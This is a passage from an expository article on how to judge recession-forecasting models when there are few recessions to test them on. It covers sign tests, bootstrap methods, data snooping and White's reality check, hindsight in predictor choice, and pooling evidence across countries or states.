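Each such episode can count as another trial in the sign test. If the method that caught all four recessions also gave no alarm in two episodes when its rival raised a false one, it would lead by six to nil. The p-value would then be 0.031, so those two episodes would be enough to make the difference significant at the 5% level. Real comparisons are seldom so one-sided, because a more sensitive model tends to catch more recessions and raise more false alarms. The count also depends on how an episode is defined.

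Michaillat illustrates how informative an expansion can be. Using data up to different dates, he counts the classifiers (each an indicator with its thresholds) that would have detected every recession since 1929 without a false alarm.

| Data up to the end of | Recessions | Classifiers with a perfect record |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 9 | 5,797 |
| 1984 | 11 | 1,974 |
| 1994 | 12 | 1,930 |
| 2004 | 13 | 1,917 |
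| 2014 | 14 | 1,917 |
| 2021 | 15 | 1,521 |
| 2025 | 15 | 1,028 |

All of these rules detected the deep recession of 2007–09, the longest since the 1930s, so it eliminated none of them. The borderline case of 2022–25, when the labour market slowed but there was no recession, was more useful for choosing among the rules because it eliminated almost a third.

Probability scores use every month, including the quiet ones. To compare models A and B, a researcher can take the gap between their squared errors in each month, $d_t=(\hat p_{A,t}-y_t)^2-(\hat p_{B,t}-y_t)^2$, and ask whether its average differs from zero. A standard error that allows for serial correlation comes from

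$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar d)\approx\frac1n\Bigl(\gamma_0+2\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\gamma_k\Bigr)$$

where $\gamma_k$ is the covariance between gaps $k$ months apart and the weights $w_k$ shrink as $k$ grows. Suppose neighbouring gaps have a correlation of 0.8 that fades geometrically. The correct standard error is then three times the naive one, and 420 months are worth about 47. An apparent t-statistic of 3, which looks decisive, is really 1.

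The block bootstrap, which resamples runs of consecutive months, estimates the same uncertainty. When Billakanti and Shin used it, their flag model had a clear lead over XGBoost only at the 3-month horizon, where the result corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.05. Monthly scores can therefore reach a significance level that four hits can't, although this p-value is probably too low because many blocks split recessions.

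Resampling whole business cycles would keep each recession intact. But with only four cycles, drawing four with replacement can produce just 35 different samples, and any given recession would be missing from 32% of resamples. A confidence interval based on so few samples would be very crude.

More data from expansions can't make up for having so few recessions. At 3 months, the flag model's smaller errors in recession months improved its overall Brier score by about 0.028 relative to XGBoost, and its larger errors in expansions offset about half of that gain. Another decade of expansion would allow a more precise estimate of the offset, but it would not show whether the gain, which comes entirely from four recessions, would recur in a fifth.

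### Picking a winner from hundreds

These calculations assume that the researcher chose the two methods in advance, but most studies try many versions. Suppose a specification (a set of predictors combined with a method) has a 50% chance of catching each of four recessions. On average, one in 16 such specifications will catch all four. Puglia and Tucker scored 636 combinations of predictors and algorithms. If each had the same 50% chance, about 40 would catch all four on average. That average holds even when the specifications resemble one another, although similar specifications tend to achieve perfect records together.

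White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, defines data snooping as using the same data more than once to choose a model or draw conclusions. A good result may then be due to chance. White considers data snooping practically unavoidable with time series, because there is usually only one history to study.

Many rules can fit a short history perfectly. Sikand and Zhang (2026), in *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data*, built 4,356 indicators from GDP announcements and combined them with 2,500 thresholds to detect recessions that had begun. Of the nearly 11 million combinations, 137,457 identified all 12 recessions from 1947 to 2021 without a false alarm. Many of these differ only by a tiny step in the threshold, so there are fewer distinct rules, but twelve recessions were still far too few to single out one. Sikand and Zhang kept two, chosen for how early and consistently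 they gave a signal, and both correctly showed no recession in 2022–25.

Michaillat also tried 4,356 indicators based on unemployment alone, and none had a perfect record for 1929–2025. A perfect record is therefore some evidence that a data series carries information about recessions, but much weaker evidence for a particular rule. Of the 5,797 classifiers that were perfect up to 1977, only 34% were still perfect after the next two recessions. Michaillat's way of choosing among them also started poorly, since the selection method that did best on the 1973–75 recession ranked 26th out of 34 on those of 1980–82.

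### Remedies for selection

White's reality check compares the best model with what luck would produce across the whole search. Let $\bar d_k$ be the average improvement of model $k$ over a benchmark. The researcher draws block-bootstrap samples, computes the improvement $\bar d_k^{\,*}$ of every model in each one, and subtracts the improvement it had in the real data. What remains is noise. The p-value is the share of samples in which the largest of these noise terms is at least as big as the best model's real improvement:

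$$p=\Pr\nolimits^{*}\Bigl(\max_k\,(\bar d_k^{\,*}-\bar d_k)\;\ge\;\max_k\,\bar d_k\Bigr)$$

The more varied the models in the search, the larger the noise maximum tends to be, and the more the winner has to achieve.

A model confidence set compares models without a benchmark. The researcher tests whether all the models are equally accurate, drops the worst if the test rejects equal accuracy, and repeats until it no longer does. The remaining set should contain the best model with a chosen probability, such as 95%. With four recessions, it would often contain most of the original models, which would be useful to report.

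Neither Billakanti and Shin nor Puglia and Tucker used either tool in their main comparisons. Billakanti and Shin used encompassing tests on one pair of models at a time. Puglia and Tucker adjusted their pairwise tests for multiple comparisons, but only after narrowing 106 sets of predictors to eight that had performed well, so the adjustment does not cover the earlier search.

Even a reality check covers only the models a researcher lists. Economists choose predictors knowing how past recessions unfolded, and part of that knowledge comes from decades of other people's failed attempts. For example, Stock and Watson (2003) report in *How Did Leading Indicator Forecasts Perform During the 2001 Recession?* that the gap between commercial-paper and Treasury-bill rates failed to move before the 1990–91 recession, so other economists proposed the spread on junk bonds instead. Later researchers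 turned to the excess bond premium. Puglia and Tucker included it in models that were supposed to forecast the 2007–09 recession, although Favara and colleagues did not publish their evidence for it until 2016. Michaillat took great care to simulate the information available to his algorithm at each date, but he admits that he "had seen the full history of the data" before he began.

Forecasts fixed in advance avoid this hindsight. Stock and Watson's experimental index, which estimated the probability of a recession six months ahead, came close to this. *A Procedure for Predicting Recessions With Leading Indicators* (1992) examines its performance from 1988 onwards, along with that of a related index that forecast growth. The indexes did well until the summer of 1990. In June the growth model forecast that Stock and Watson's index of current activity would fall at an annual rate of 0.4% over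 the next three months, and it fell at a rate of 0.8%. But the model then missed the sharp declines of October and November.

University at Albany's *Econ Professor Wins Prize for Paper Forecasting Recession* (2022) reported that a prize-winning paper by Kajal Lahiri and Cheng Yang, based on daily yield spreads, had found an 80% likelihood of the United States entering a recession in early 2023. No recession came. If 80% was the right probability, there was still a one-in-five chance of that outcome. A rival who had said 20% would have given the outcome four times the probability, which is evidence in the rival's favour but hardly conclusive. Preregistering forecasts rules out hindsight, but it doesn't provide more recessions to test them on. Nor does it prevent selection if fifty people register forecasts and the public remembers only the one who was right.

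### Recessions with different causes

Waiting for more recessions would help less than the table of catch rates suggests, because recessions arise in different ways. Stock and Watson trace those of the early 1980s to the Federal Reserve's efforts to reduce inflation. The 1990 recession followed a sharp fall in consumption after Iraq invaded Kuwait and oil prices rose. In the 2001 recession, businesses cut investment, especially in information technology.

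The indicators that were useful changed from one recession to the next, as the causes did. Building permits and consumer confidence fell sharply around the start of the 1990 recession but stayed strong well into the 2001 recession. The term spread gave a clear early signal in 2000 but none in 1990. Stock and Watson tested how well 37 indicators forecast GDP growth four quarters ahead around the 2001 recession, compared with a forecast based on past GDP alone. The 10-year minus 3-month spread cut the mean squared error by 38%, while building permits raised it by 7% and the University of Michigan's index of consumer expectations more than doubled it. In their earlier paper, almost all of 45 indicators had failed to forecast the 1990 downturn, and the few that did forecast it had given unclear signals before the recessions of the 1970s and 1980s.

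A longer sample would give a more precise estimate of a method's past performance, but it wouldn't show what mix of causes future recessions will have. Suppose a method catches 95% of the recessions that follow tight money and 20% of the others. If three-quarters of past recessions followed tight money, its overall catch rate is 76%. If only a quarter of future recessions have that cause, the rate falls to 39%. Ng's models, which failed when she moved them from one half of her sample to the other, may have been affected by such a change as well as by too little data.

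The NBER chronology contains 34 recessions since 1857, enough for a reasonable sign test, but most happened in a different economy, before the United States had modern monetary policy or deposit insurance. The procedures for dating recessions have also changed considerably.

### Could other countries or US states supply more recessions?

Pooling countries requires two assumptions: that indicators predict recessions in the same way everywhere, and that the countries' recessions are reasonably independent. The second is plainly false for 2008 and 2020, when many countries went into recession together. If outcomes in $m$ places have an average correlation $r$ with one another, pooling multiplies the information by roughly

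$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

With ten countries and a correlation of $r = 0.5$, the gain is a factor of 1.8. Another forty countries would raise it only to about 2, because the factor cannot exceed $1/r$.

The first assumption is doubtful as well. In Chen's eight-country test, the debt service ratio improved forecasts in some countries and worsened them in others. Simple rules for detecting a recession that has already begun may transfer better between countries. Michaillat cites a study by Miyahara and Betschka that found rules based on a rise in unemployment also work well abroad.

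*Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data* (2026) applies Michaillat's procedure to Japanese unemployment and vacancies, building 95,832 indicators and keeping six classifiers. Because it selects new rules on Japanese data, it tests whether the procedure can find a good fit in another country. It is a weak test of whether the American evidence carries over. To test that, a researcher would have to fix the rule on US data and then apply it to Japan unchanged.

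US states share a currency, a central bank and a legal system, which makes a common relationship between predictors and recessions more plausible but also makes their recessions more alike. With fifty states and a correlation of 0.6, the effective sample size grows by a factor of 1.6. State data add even less evidence about the yield curve, since the term spread is the same in every state in any given month. They could add more about payrolls, jobless claims and housing, which differ between states. However, the NBER committee dates only national recessions, so researchers would first need to construct the state dates.

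### Forecasting growth instead

A continuous target such as GDP growth gets more information out of the same history than a yes-or-no target, which treats a quarter with 0.5% growth the same as one with 5% growth. Nyman and Ormerod had 105 quarters of growth to test their forest on, although these amount to fewer than 105 independent observations because consecutive quarters are related. Stock and Watson preferred growth forecasts for the same reason. Their test period contained only one turning point, the peak of March 2001, and they judged that it would reveal less about the indicators than quarterly growth rates would.

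Using growth as the target assumes that whatever predicts growth in ordinary quarters also predicts slumps. The 2001 results cast doubt on this, because the term spread and share prices both improved the growth forecasts but still predicted positive growth, so neither signalled a recession. A model can score well by distinguishing 2% growth from 4% and still miss recessions. Researchers who use a growth target should report the errors for recession quarters separately, although those quarters again provide only four independent episodes.
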